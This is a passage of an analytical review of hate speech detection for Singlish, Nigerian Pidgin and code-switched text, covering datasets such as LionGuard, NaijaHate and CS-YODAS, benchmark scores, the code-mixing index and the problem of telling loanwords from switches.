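Models trained only on English missed almost three quarters of the hateful Singlish. Most of the difficulty seems to come from this kind of test, which is meant to expose weaknesses, rather than from Singlish itself. The models trained on all three languages scored 0.535 on the original English HateCheck, only 0.028 higher than on Singlish.

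Ng and colleagues point to larger gaps on harmless messages that name a group. In one set of these, the average F1 was 0.799 in English and 0.598 in Singlish. The low Singlish score overstates the models' errors, because they labelled about 99% of the Singlish messages correctly. The set has no hateful messages, so even one harmless message labelled hateful gives the hateful class an F1 of zero and roughly halves the model's macro-F1.

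The overall gap between English and Singlish may also be small because the test's Singlish is close to English. Some of the Singlish messages are English sentences with a particle such as *lah* at the end. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that directly translated templates can miss local ways of expressing hate and that the test doesn't represent the code-switching common in Singapore.

Newer models do much better. In *SEAHateCheck*, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.831 on the Singlish messages without extra training. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, rose from 0.745 to 0.862 after training on hate speech datasets in eight languages, with English data used in place of Singlish. The o3 model scored higher on Indonesian (0.890), Vietnamese (0.876), Tamil and Malay than on Singlish, so English vocabulary did not make Singlish especially easy for it. Its lower Singlish score may be partly due to disguised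 spellings, which the Singlish test includes but the Malay and Tamil tests do not.

### LionGuard and LionGuard 2

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built LionGuard from comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on a popular forum and Singapore-related parts of Reddit. Foo and Khoo took 69,000 comments from threads on controversial topics or with offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest.

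Three language models (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled all 138,000 comments for seven kinds of unsafe content, using instructions that defined Singlish slang. To train the overall safe-or-unsafe detector, Foo and Khoo kept only the 99,597 comments on which all three models agreed. Just 537 of the 138,000 comments were labelled "hateful", so LionGuard had far more examples of rudeness than of hate speech to learn from.

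Foo and Khoo also paid 95 people in Singapore to label 11,997 of the comments, with three people labelling each comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time. When the people agreed with one another and the models did too, the people and the models gave the same label in 94.1% of cases. This is good evidence for the models' labels on the easier comments, but it leaves out the disputed ones.

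LionGuard scored 0.819 on unsafe content, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Meta's LlamaGuard. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. For hateful content alone, LionGuard scored 0.480 and OpenAI's service 0.228. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard had lower precision than OpenAI's service (0.63 against 0.74) but much higher recall (0.81 against 0.56).

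This comparison favours LionGuard, because the three models that labelled its training data also labelled the test. A detector can score higher by learning how those models label text, as well as by learning Singlish. Tan and colleagues later tested an updated version, LionGuard 1.1, on SGHateCheck's Singlish messages, and it scored below every system they compared it with, which suggests that the shared labelling may have raised LionGuard's earlier score.

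For LionGuard 2, they used 26,207 training texts: 20,333 local comments, 2,098 that a language model had rewritten as chatbot queries, and 3,776 from public English datasets. They compared six language models with six human annotators and chose the three that best matched them to label the data. The detector itself is a small classifier that uses numerical representations of text from OpenAI. These are its F1 scores on Singlish:

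| System | RabakBench | SGHateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.696 | 0.822 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.660 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.640 | 0.896 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.625 | 0.818 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.606 | 0.688 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 0.584 | 0.455 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.552 | 0.859 |

RabakBench, a set of Singaporean test messages, uses the same categories of harm as LionGuard 2, which gives LionGuard 2 an advantage. SGHateCheck is a more independent test, but its scores are easy to overrate because about 78% of its Singlish messages are hateful. A program that flagged every message would score about 0.88. If Tan and colleagues kept that proportion of hateful messages, only LionGuard 2 and OpenAI's service scored higher.

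Tan and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on different data. It reached an average F1 of 0.803 with local comments alone, 0.453 with public English datasets alone, and 0.815 with both. They conclude that local data matters most. That is probably right for Singapore, but the final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts, and training on less data usually gives worse results anyway. Training on equal amounts of each would be a fairer test.

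GovTech also uses LionGuard to evaluate other models. Lim and colleagues, including Foo and Khoo, trained a language model to respond more safely to Singlish prompts and used LionGuard to identify toxic responses. Any Singlish insult that LionGuard misses could make their model look safer than it is, much as Perspective's mistakes can carry over into the models it is used to evaluate.

### NaijaHate: random tweets from Nigeria

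NaijaHate shows how much easier the usual tests are than everyday moderation. Tonneau and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, and 1% in a mixture of the two. Four annotators, from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled 35,976 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three people judging each tweet.

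About 30,000 of those tweets were a random sample, and only 49 (0.16%) were hateful. A second test set, made up of tweets that detectors had scored highly, was half hateful. The table gives average precision, a measure much like LionGuard's, on both:

| Detector | Half-hateful set | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 0.603 | 0.031 |
| Perspective | 0.602 | 0.043 |
| XLM-T, trained on HateXplain | 0.518 | 0.006 |
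| XLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 0.845 | 0.225 |
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 0.885 | 0.340 |

The two XLM-T rows are the most informative because they use the same language model. It was almost useless on a random sample of Nigerian tweets when trained on American data, but did much better with about 4,000 Nigerian examples. The sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance.

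Training on Nigerian data was not enough by itself to detect hate speech well. XLM-T scored 0.033 on the random tweets after training on a Nigerian dataset about hatred of Fulani herders, and 0.019 after training on one about protests and an election. Both datasets cover fewer kinds of hate than NaijaHate, so NaijaHate's advantage comes partly from its range of topics.

The results also provide little evidence about Pidgin specifically, because most Nigerian tweets are in English. BERTweet, which had been trained only on English tweets before NaijaHate, matched a model that had also been trained on all 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. With the best detectors, moderators would have to review about 9,200 tweets a day, 1% of the total, to catch 60% of the hateful ones.

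### EkoHate and the Pidgin part of AfriHate

EkoHate has 3,398 tweets from the 2023 election for governor of Lagos, collected from the accounts of three candidates and the replies to them. Wang and colleagues list it as one of their nine code-switched datasets, but only 26% of the tweets mix languages. Another 63% are in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin (which the dataset calls Naija) and 4% in Yoruba. Two students labelled every tweet and met to settle their disagreements. Their agreement score was a moderate 0.43.

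Ilevbare and colleagues trained an English Twitter model on these tweets to distinguish normal tweets from abusive or hateful ones, which they grouped as offensive. It scored 0.951 overall, 0.947 on English, 0.954 on code-switched tweets and 0.823 on Pidgin. The test had only 25 Pidgin tweets, so a few mistakes could account for the lower score. On a harder version of the task with four labels, a model built for African languages did no better than the English one (0.699 against 0.703).

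The same English model scored only 0.711 on EkoHate after training on OLID, a widely used English dataset of offensive tweets. Unfamiliar Pidgin and Yoruba words may have lowered the score, but most of EkoHate is in English, so differences in topic and labelling could account for much of the drop.

AfriHate has far more data for Nigerian Pidgin itself, with 10,599 tweets (1,177 hateful, 5,238 abusive and 4,184 neutral). Three native speakers labelled every tweet, with an agreement score of 0.65. However, the tweet that Muhammad and colleagues give as their Pidgin example is ordinary English, and their translation is identical to the original.

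The source of the tweets may partly explain this. Muhammad and colleagues added tweets from NaijaHate to the Pidgin part and relabelled those that NaijaHate had marked as hateful or offensive. NaijaHate contains much more English than Pidgin, so some English would remain if they did not separate the two. Because the datasets overlap, researchers who train a detector on one should remove the shared tweets before testing it on the other.

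### Creoles with little or no data

The list of 135 datasets compiled by Wang and colleagues includes none for Jamaican or Mauritian Creole, or for Haitian Creole, which has roughly twice as many speakers as Singapore has residents. Such datasets may still exist.

Existing English tools partly work on English-based creoles, which may partly explain why researchers cover these creoles first. Haitian and Mauritian Creole fit this explanation because they take most of their words from French, but Jamaican Creole doesn't, because it takes most of its words from English. Money and population probably matter too. Singapore has a government agency that builds its own detectors, and Nigeria has more than 200 million people.

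Clearer signs of the same imbalance appear within Nigeria. AfriHate has 1,177 hateful tweets in Pidgin but only 744 in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba combined, although each of those languages has tens of millions of speakers. Pidgin's total of 10,599 tweets is the second largest of AfriHate's 15 languages, after Swahili's. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) describes the few earlier datasets meant for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo as either entirely English or less than 8% in those languages.

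Pidgin and Singlish still deserve attention because American data serves their speakers badly, but work on them does not automatically help speakers of neighbouring languages. In Singapore, the SGHateCheck models trained on English, Mandarin and Malay caught 45.5% of the hateful Singlish messages but only 5.8% of the Tamil ones. LionGuard 2 scored 0.666 on Tamil in RabakBench, compared with 0.881 on Singlish. Tan and colleagues found that adding local comments translated into Tamil by a language model lowered the scores. Better results will probably require comments written by Tamil speakers.

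## Why almost every code-switched dataset contains English

All nine code-switched hate speech datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues contain English. Six combine it with Hindi, one with Malayalam, one with Bengali, and one with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The main reason is probably that people who mix languages mix in English more than any other language. Researchers' choices also matter, but they mostly affect which mixtures get a dataset.

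### The nine datasets

| Languages mixed | Datasets | Years | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English | 6 | 2018–2024 | Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Instagram |
| Bengali and English | 1 | 2023 | Facebook |
| Malayalam and English | 1 | 2024 | YouTube |
| Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English | 1 | 2024 | Twitter |

At least six of the nine datasets date from 2023 or 2024. One of the older Hindi–English datasets, by Bohra and colleagues, has 4,575 tweets, 36% of them hateful, according to *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021). Some messages in "code-switched" datasets use only one language, including most tweets in EkoHate, the Yoruba dataset.

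The list is incomplete. *HateDay* (2024), a paper on hate speech in a single day of tweets, names two more datasets of mixed-language hate speech, one covering English and other Nigerian languages and the other from Kenya. Neither is a clear example of a dataset without English. Wang and colleagues could easily have missed datasets like these, given how limited their search was.

All nine datasets cover languages from countries that Britain once ruled. English remains an important language of schooling and government in most of those countries, so it is the obvious language for people there to mix with their own.

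### English in code-switching research generally

English is just as prominent in research on code-switching that has nothing to do with hate speech. Winata and colleagues collected more than 400 papers on code-switching, mainly from the two largest archives of language and speech research, up to October 2022. The five pairs they found most often all include English:

| Language pair | Publications | From shared tasks |
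|---|---|---|
| Hindi–English | 128 | 30 (23%) |
| Spanish–English | 86 | 40 (47%) |
| Chinese–English | 47 | 5 (11%) |
| Tamil–English | 39 | 17 (44%) |
| Malayalam–English | 25 | 13 (52%) |

Spanish–English and Chinese–English rank second and third here, but none of the nine hate speech datasets covers either pair. A language pair can therefore attract plenty of general research without having a well-known hate speech dataset.

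Research on speech is even more concentrated. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 127 papers on software that transcribes mixed speech. Mandarin–English, Hindi–English and Arabic–English account for about 76% of the papers, and Mandarin–English alone for about 55%. Of the 22 public datasets listed in the review, only a Frisian–Dutch one clearly lacks English, though a Kazakh one probably does too. The review's table gives no second language for the Kazakh dataset, which by the table's convention means English, but Winata and colleagues cite work from the same year by the dataset's lead author as Russian–Kazakh.

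The newest review, *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), covers 1,451 papers up to October 2026. It gives no count for each language pair, but reports that mixtures of English with Indian languages or Chinese dominate and that pairs involving African languages are rare. It includes only papers that transfer data, models or knowledge between code-switched text and the separate languages, or that compare the two, so it does not cover the whole field.

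### How often people mix with English

Counts of papers can't show whether code-switched datasets contain English because researchers favour it or because people often mix it with other languages. Finding out requires looking for code-switching without choosing the language pair in advance, as *CS-YODAS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did with YouTube videos.

They started from 166,000 hours of speech in 75 languages, with automatic transcripts. The team used a language model to list the languages in each line of transcript and kept lines with at least two. Annotators then checked 200 of these lines for each of seven matrix languages: Arabic, Mandarin Chinese, Czech, French, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. They recorded whether the transcript was correct, whether both languages were really there, which was the matrix language, and whether the words from the second language were all names.

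Only 18% of the lines they evaluated were real code-switching. The common false alarms were transcription errors, names, and words that look alike in two languages. The team gave the model 100 checked examples from the relevant language and had it answer the annotators' questions for every remaining candidate. This raised precision to 70% (84 of the 120 test lines the model accepted were real), but the model missed about half of the real code-switched lines.

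The finished collection has 313 hours of speech. Only 37 of those hours are code-switched sentences, and the rest is what the speakers said in the 15 seconds before and after. The results varied greatly between languages:

| Matrix language | Lines identified as mixed | Precision | Hours in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.87% | 83% | 21.2 |
| Arabic | 1.64% | 55% | 2.8 |
| French | 0.66% | 60% | 273.7 |
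| Mandarin | 0.52% | 77% | 4.1 |
| Russian | 0.01% | 100% (two lines) | 8.9 |

English was the embedded language in 85.6% of the data. Arabic had the largest share of mixing with other languages, at 27.6%, and the most common of these was Egyptian Arabic. French came next at 14.6%, most often with Arabic. English was even more dominant in the other five languages than in French.

French makes up 88% of the hours, so the overall figure of 85.6% is close to a figure for French alone. Precision for French was also only 60%, on a small test. But even large errors would leave English well ahead. If 40% of the collection were not really code-switched, and the model had wrongly detected English in all of those cases, English would still account for 45.6 of every 60 real examples, or 76%.

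Other limits are harder to quantify. The model may recognise English better than smaller languages, in which case it would miss a larger share of the non-English switches. Some of the English words may also be loanwords, since mixing was unusually common in videos about games, the internet and computers. It was less common in videos about government, people and society, which are closer to the subjects of most hate speech. These are also recordings, while the hate speech datasets are text. Hamed, Sabty and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP*, point out that having to change scripts may discourage people from mixing Arabic with a European language in writing.

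The biggest gap in CS-YODAS is its choice of seven languages, which leaves out Kazakh, Guarani and Turkish. Speakers often mix these with Russian, Spanish and German, respectively. CS-YODAS is therefore good evidence that English is the usual second language for speakers of several very large languages, but not that this holds everywhere.

### Mixing without English

In Algeria, which France ruled until 1962, people commonly mix Arabic with French. Guellil, Adeel and colleagues (2021) write in *Sexism detection* that people in Egypt and the Gulf often use English as their second language, while those in Algeria and Tunisia often use French. One YouTube comment they collected reads "merci pour ces informations. Allah yarham chouhada" ("thank you for this information. May God have mercy on the martyrs"). The first sentence is French and the second is Arabic written in Latin letters.

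Other language pairs have similar histories. Guarani and Spanish are both official languages of Paraguay, and many Paraguayans combine them in everyday speech. Kazakhs mix Kazakh with Russian after a long period of Russian and Soviet rule. Turkish–German mixing arose instead from the migration of Turkish workers to West Germany from the 1960s.

Colonial history contributes to the presence of English in these datasets mainly by shaping how people speak, rather than which languages researchers choose. British rule helped make English the language that people in India and Nigeria mix with their other languages, just as French rule did for French in Algeria. A researcher who recorded conversations in Delhi with no interest in English would still collect a lot of it.

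Arabic speakers also switch between Modern Standard Arabic and their regional variety, which researchers have studied a great deal. Hamed and colleagues list 32 text studies on identifying the language of each word, and 19 of them deal with Standard and spoken Arabic. Other pairs without English get much less attention. Winata and colleagues cite four papers on Turkish–German and one each on Russian–Kazakh, Russian–Tatar, Basque–Spanish and Wixarika–Spanish (Wixarika is an Indigenous language of Mexico).

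### Abuse datasets for these mixtures

Very few of these studies concern abuse. In the whole field of code-switched Arabic, Hamed and colleagues found three papers that do, and all three provide data:

- **Abainia (2019)** built a collection of Algerian Arabic in Latin letters mixed with French. It serves several purposes, including translation and the detection of emotion as well as abuse.
- **Guellil and colleagues (2021)** collected Algerian comments about women in Arabic, French and English.
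- **Alhazmi and colleagues (2024)** worked on Arabic mixed with foreign languages that the survey does not name.

Hamed and colleagues list English alongside French even for the two Algerian collections. French is probably more important in both, given how people speak in Algeria, but neither is a clear case of a dataset without English.

Guellil and colleagues found 335 YouTube videos about women, downloaded 373,984 comments and drew 5,000 at random. Three native Arabic speakers labelled each comment as hateful towards women or not. The team kept the 3,798 comments on which all three agreed, and 792 of these (21%) were hateful. Only part of the collection is code-switched, because some comments are entirely in one language. The final version excludes the French and Arabic comment about the martyrs because the annotators disagreed about whether it was relevant.

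None of the three papers deals with abuse in mixtures of Standard and spoken Arabic, even though Egyptian Arabic was the most common non-English language that Yan and colleagues found mixed into Arabic. This may be partly because dataset makers label such data "Arabic" or "Levantine" rather than code-switched. Switching into English or French is much easier to see than switching between Standard and spoken Arabic, which share many words, so even trained annotators find it hard to say where one ends and the other begins.

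Wang and colleagues list no datasets for Guarani–Spanish, Kazakh–Russian or Turkish–German. Such datasets may exist anyway, since English search terms can miss papers in Spanish or Russian.

### Shared tasks

Research on abuse in code-switched text depends heavily on shared tasks. Winata and colleagues counted papers by subject in the main archive of text research:

| Subject | Papers | From shared tasks |
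|---|---|---|
| Abusive or offensive language | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| Sentiment (positive or negative opinion) | 61 | 30 (49%) |
| Language identification | 63 | 17 (27%) |

The organisers of a few contests can therefore largely decide which language mixtures researchers study for abuse. Much of the research on Tamil–English and Malayalam–English comes from contests on the languages of southern India. Without contest papers, the number of publications would fall from 25 to 12 for Malayalam–English and from 39 to 22 for Tamil–English.

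But removing those papers would not change the order of the five leading pairs. Hindi–English would still be first with 98, followed by Spanish–English with 46 and Chinese–English with 42. This comparison understates the effect of shared tasks, because researchers often keep using a task's dataset in their own papers for years. Even so, shared tasks seem to affect how much attention a pair gets more than they affect whether the pair includes English.

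Contests can also draw researchers to mixtures without English, as happened with Arabic. Contests on code-switching in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021 included Standard and Egyptian Arabic, which became the most studied mixture within Arabic. In most of these contests, teams had to identify the language of each word or find names, and the last was on translation. If one of them had been about abuse, there might now be a well-known hate speech dataset for this mixture.

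### Tools and existing data

A comparison of Hindi and Mandarin suggests that the languages researchers study depend more on available data than on how often speakers mix them. Yan and colleagues identified 6.87% of Hindi lines as mixed and 0.52% of Mandarin ones, a thirteenfold difference. Their method caught a similar share of the real switches in both languages (82% and 74%), so it can't explain much of the gap. Yet Agro and colleagues found in their review that Mandarin–English appears in about five times as many papers as Hindi–English. They attribute this partly to two large Mandarin–English datasets, one of which appears in about a quarter of all the papers. About 77% of the papers use data that other people can obtain.

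English also makes a new project easier because many resources already exist for that half of the mixture. Of the 1,451 papers that Mazumder and Anil reviewed, 1,045 use data, models or knowledge from single languages to help a system handle mixed text. A team working on Hindi–English can use the large English datasets and existing language models, while one working on Guarani–Spanish can draw on Spanish, which has less hate speech data than English but far more than Guarani. A team working on two small languages may have almost nothing to use. Mazumder and Anil point to this problem for African languages, many of which lack strong models.

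CS-YODAS may itself add to English's lead. Yan and colleagues used it to train software that recognises which languages a speaker is mixing, then tested it on sentences read aloud. A version trained only on artificial mixtures failed on all six language pairs tested. With CS-YODAS added, it identified 51.1% of the French–English sentences and 19.3% of the Hindi–English ones, but still almost none that mixed English with Mandarin, Arabic, Japanese or Russian. Accuracy stayed at or near zero for every pair with less than about five hours of real mixed speech. The team used only the examples with English as the embedded language, so the collection's French–Arabic speech did not produce a tool for that pair.

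### Where the researchers are

Where researchers work may influence which languages their datasets contain, but none of these studies tests this. Yu and colleagues found that most non-English datasets come from countries where the dataset's language is official. Similarly, Indian teams may build Hindi–English datasets because they can read the messages and find annotators.

However, India has hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers, and Hindi had the highest rate of mixing in CS-YODAS. The count of six datasets out of nine could reflect the number of people who write this way as easily as the number of researchers. Separating the two would require comparing countries where people mix languages equally often but the number of researchers differs widely.

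### How much each explanation accounts for

Speakers' habits could explain, almost on their own, why all nine datasets contain English. The nine contain only four different mixtures. If each mixture had an 86% chance of including English, the rate in CS-YODAS, all four would include it about 54% of the time. The chance is probably higher for these languages, because most of them come from India, and English was more dominant in Hindi than in the collection as a whole. Nine datasets are therefore too few to show that researchers avoid mixtures without English.

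Researchers' choices explain the unevenness better than speakers' habits do. Mandarin–English has five times as many speech papers as Hindi–English, and there is no dataset of abuse in mixed Standard and spoken Arabic, even though many studies cover that mixture for other purposes. Speakers' habits alone would not produce these gaps. In both cases, researchers focused on areas where a large dataset or a contest already existed.

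The two explanations also reinforce each other. People in India mix Hindi with English, which gives researchers a reason to build the first Hindi–English dataset, and that dataset makes the next project easier. Algerians mix Arabic with French just as naturally, but they have had fewer datasets and no comparable series of contests on detecting abuse. A single well-run contest on detecting abuse in Arabic–French text would be a good test of whether a lack of data or a lack of interest has held the work back more. If teams entered and kept using the data afterwards, as they did with Standard and Egyptian Arabic, the lack of data was probably the bigger obstacle.

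## What the English words do in a code-switched message

English words can make up much of a code-switched message without contributing any of its abuse. In one study of Hindi–English tweets, over 90% of the swear words were in the Hindi parts. The code-mixing index, the usual measure of mixing, does not show this because it only compares how many words come from each language. Its value also depends on whether annotators label a word such as "school" as English or Hindi.

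### Tagging words and computing the index

To measure how much English a message contains, researchers first tag each word with its language. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) did this for 25,772 Hindi–English sentences. A Microsoft program tagged each word as English, Hindi or other, and three people fluent in both languages then corrected the tags, changing 19% of them on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored an F1 of 0.927, against 0.744 for the Microsoft program. But Sheth and colleagues had removed hate speech and other abuse from the collection, so these scores don't show how well either tags insults.

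Some words don't fit a single language. *TurEngMix* (2026), a collection of Turkish–English posts, has separate tags for names (1,042 of its 15,012 words and symbols) and for words that combine the two languages (189). The annotators disagreed about language mostly when tagging established loanwords such as *videolar*, which is "video" with a Turkish plural ending.

The code-mixing index, which Amitava Das and Björn Gambäck introduced in 2014, turns the tags into a score for each message:

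Code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the most frequent language ÷ words that have a language)

Take the invented sentence "Rahul ne meeting mein mera project phir se reject kiya" ("Rahul rejected my project again in the meeting"). It has ten words. "Rahul" is a name, so it has no language. Six words are Hindi and three ("meeting", "project" and "reject") are English:

100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 9) = 33

A message in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 50.

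"Yaar, Rahul is such a kutta, he rejected mera project" ("Man, Rahul is such a dog, he rejected my project") also scores 33, because it has one name, six English words and three Hindi ones. But the first sentence is a harmless complaint with Hindi grammar, while this one is an insult with mostly English grammar and a Hindi swear word. The score doesn't show which language supplies the grammar, so researchers have to label that separately, as Sheth and colleagues did.

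The index can also affect which messages enter a dataset. Sheth and colleagues kept only sentences that scored at least 9. A twelve-word Hindi sentence with one English word scores 8, so this rule would exclude it. An abuse dataset with the same threshold would lose long Hindi messages whose only English word was a slur.

### Loanword or switch

The index depends heavily on how annotators treat loanwords. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, ran into this problem while looking for messages that mixed Kazakh and Russian, which share most of their alphabet, in a large collection of online comments and reviews. He began by flagging any message that contained both a letter specific to Kazakh and one specific to Russian. This rule flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages, but when he checked them by hand, only 460 of these (under 2%) switched language.

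Most of the others were Kazakh messages with Russian loanwords. For example, *Kachestvosy zhaqsy, arzan* ("The quality is good, it's cheap") is a Kazakh sentence that uses the Russian word for quality with a Kazakh ending. Under Savelyev's written rule, this counts as Kazakh. A message counts as mixed if it has a clause in each language, such as a Russian clause praising the courier followed by a Kazakh one saying the delivery was on time.

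He labelled 3,076 messages by this rule and tested several systems on 461 of them:

| System | Macro-F1 | Precision on mixed messages | Recall on mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeLI, a language identifier | 0.697 | 0.589 | 0.534 |
| HeLI, with shared loanwords removed | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| FastText | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.491 |
| Simple model of three-letter sequences | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.708 |
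| Lingua, a language identifier | 0.886 | 0.768 | 0.988 |
| XLM-R, a multilingual language model | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Savelyev concludes that the annotation rule matters more than the model. The fall from 27,628 messages to 460 shows that a careless definition can make mixing look far more common than it is. But the model matters too, since the systems in the table were all tested on the same labels and their scores still ranged from 0.683 to 0.966. He did not train the same model under two rules, which would have tested his claim directly.

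Savelyev was the only annotator, and he didn't always follow the rule as stated. At least five of the messages he labelled "mixed" have a single Kazakh word in an otherwise Russian sentence. Still, XLM-R learned to reproduce his labels from 2,691 training examples, so a good model can apply a distinction like this once someone has drawn it.

The same problem affects English words in Hindi. *All that is English may be Hindi* (Patro, Samanta and colleagues, 2017) ranked 230 English nouns by how likely Hindi speakers were to have borrowed them. Each noun's score was the number of Twitter users who had put it in a Hindi or mostly Hindi tweet, divided by the number who had used it in an English one. Annotators then saw tweets in which software had tagged the noun as English and all or most of the other words as Hindi. They changed the noun's tag to Hindi in 88% of cases for nouns at the top of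 the ranking, about 60% for those in the middle and about 15% for those at the bottom.

"Film" and "school" are typical loanwords. "School" has largely replaced the Hindi *vidyalaya* in everyday use. "Thing", by contrast, usually appears among other English words and is more likely to be a switch.

If an annotator decided that "meeting" and "project" were now Hindi words, the first invented sentence would have eight Hindi words and one English word, and its index would drop from 33 to 11. A rule about loanwords can also determine which posts a dataset includes. *PERCEPT* (2026), a Persian–English collection, excludes established English loanwords from its count of mixed words and discards any post left with none.

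Language models can't reliably tell loanwords from switches without guidance. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025), in *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, asked three models to find the loanwords in sentences from ten languages, not including Hindi. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had an average F1 of 0.466. Giving the models a definition that separated loanwords from switches prevented some errors but caused others. GPT-4.1, for instance, tended not to count words that looked English as loanwords, even ones that monolingual French speakers use, such as *deal*. A smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.851, which fits Savelyev's result with XLM-R. Newer models may need less help. In *PERCEPT*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.908 on a different task, picking out the English words in Persian posts while ignoring established loanwords.

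A detector that processes the whole message doesn't need language tags, so a wrong tag on "school" does no direct harm. The tags matter when a company uses them to choose a detector for a message, or when a researcher uses them to claim that a dataset is code-switched.

### Which language carries the abuse

In *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*, Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016) found that over 90% of the swear words in a sample of Hindi-English tweets were in the Hindi parts. They collected 430,000 tweets from about 125,000 users between December 2014 and February 2015, using Indian hashtags about sport, films, politics and current events. The sample was the 3,357 tweets that had at least five Hindi words in a row and at least five English words in a row.

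They also used software to classify the opinion in each part:

| | Hindi parts | English parts |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 39% | 45% |
| Negative opinion | 22% | 14% |
| Negative parts for every positive one | 2.2 | 0.34 |

People gave opinions in both Hindi and English, but were much more likely to be negative in Hindi. Tweets that paired negative Hindi with positive English were about ten times as common as the reverse. Rudra and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to swear in their first language, or may choose English for positive messages because it is the language of aspiration in India.

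The opinion figures are less certain than the swearing figure. The software classified sentiment correctly only 62–64% of the time, and it used separate classifiers for Hindi and English, which could be biased in different directions. The swearing figure depends on lists of swear words, so its main risk is that one language's list was more complete. Each tweet also needed five words in a row from each language, so the sample has few if any messages of one important kind, Hindi sentences with a single English insult.

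A later study, *I may talk in English but gaali toh Hindi mein hi denge* (Grover, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017), also supports this, based on swearing by Hindi–English speakers on social networks. The second half of its title means roughly "but I'll swear only in Hindi". According to *Code-Switching Patterns Can Be an Effective Route to Improve Performance* (Bansal, Vishal and colleagues, 2020), the 2017 study found that people who code-switch strongly prefer to swear in their dominant language. It is not fully independent of the earlier study, since Koustav Rudra and Monojit Choudhury worked on both.

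Hindi insults also appear in mostly English text. *‘Bad’ Indian English on Reddit* examined millions of words from two Indian English forums and found extensive swearing with Hindi words, although both forums have rules against abuse.

English does supply some of the abuse. *Sociolinguistically Informed Interpretability* (Tatariya, Lent and colleagues, 2024) reports another finding by Grover and colleagues, that "fuck" is the swear word Hinglish speakers use most online. But swearing isn't the same as hate speech, since people swear at cricket results and can demean a religious group without swearing. None of these studies measured which language the hateful part of a message is in.

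### What a detector would miss if it read only the English

Bansal and colleagues quote a tweet that annotators had labelled hateful: "I hate my university, koi us jagah ko aag laga dey". The English part is a student's complaint, and the Hindi part means "someone set fire to that place". A detector that could process only English might flag the tweet because of the word "hate", but it would miss the call for arson. If the tweet had begun "I'm leaving my university", the English part would give no reason to flag it.

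In tweets like those that Rudra and colleagues studied, such a detector would recognize less than a tenth of the swear words. It could still catch some abuse from other clues, such as the name of a religious group next to a hostile English word. But if someone writes a compliment in English and then an insult in Hindi, the detector could misclassify the message as friendly because of the English. Better English training data would help little with these messages.

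### Two abuse datasets and their language counts

It is surprisingly hard to find out how much English an abuse dataset contains, even when its makers have measured it. Pandey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets*, gathered comments in Latin letters from Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. Of the 5,000 Nepali–English comments, 2,632 are abusive, as are 1,200 of the 2,000 Telugu–English ones. They report the following mix of languages:

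| Comments | Telugu–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Telugu or Nepali | 1,917 (95.85%) | 850 (34.0%) |
| Code-mixed | 80 (4.0%) | 820 (32.8%) |
| Other | 3 (0.15%) | 50 (2.0%) |
| Stated total | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The Nepali rows add up to only 1,720 of the 2,500 comments, which are themselves half of the dataset. The missing 780 may be mostly English comments, since the table has no row for those, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

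Most comments in the Telugu column have a code-mixing index of 0, which suggests that the "Telugu–English" dataset contains hardly any mixing. Pandey and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and suspect that their software mistook Telugu words in Latin letters for English. But then the comments should have counted as mostly English, and the table lists them as mostly Telugu.

One of their examples shows the error. "Nuvvu chesina thing chala worst" means roughly "what you did is terrible". It has three Telugu words and two English ones, so its index should be 40. If the software tags all five as English, the index is 0, the same as for a comment written entirely in Telugu. A user can't tell from a column of zeros whether the comments are all Telugu, all English, or mixed and wrongly tagged. A Telugu speaker could find out by tagging a few hundred of the comments by hand.

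### Whether the pattern of switching helps

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a detector could learn from the switching between languages, regardless of what the words meant. They used the Hindi–English tweets that Bohra and colleagues had published in 2018, just over a third of which were hateful. Two members of the team tagged every word by language. The team used the tags to calculate nine numbers for each tweet, including how often it switched in each direction, what share of its words were Hindi, and how long the runs of each language were.

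These patterns had almost no connection with hate. Tweets with an English word surrounded by Hindi were hateful 36% of the time, and other tweets 41%. The correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Hateful tweets had an average of 1.49 switches and harmless ones 1.54. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4.34 switches per tweet for the same data, so at least one of these figures is wrong or counts something different.)

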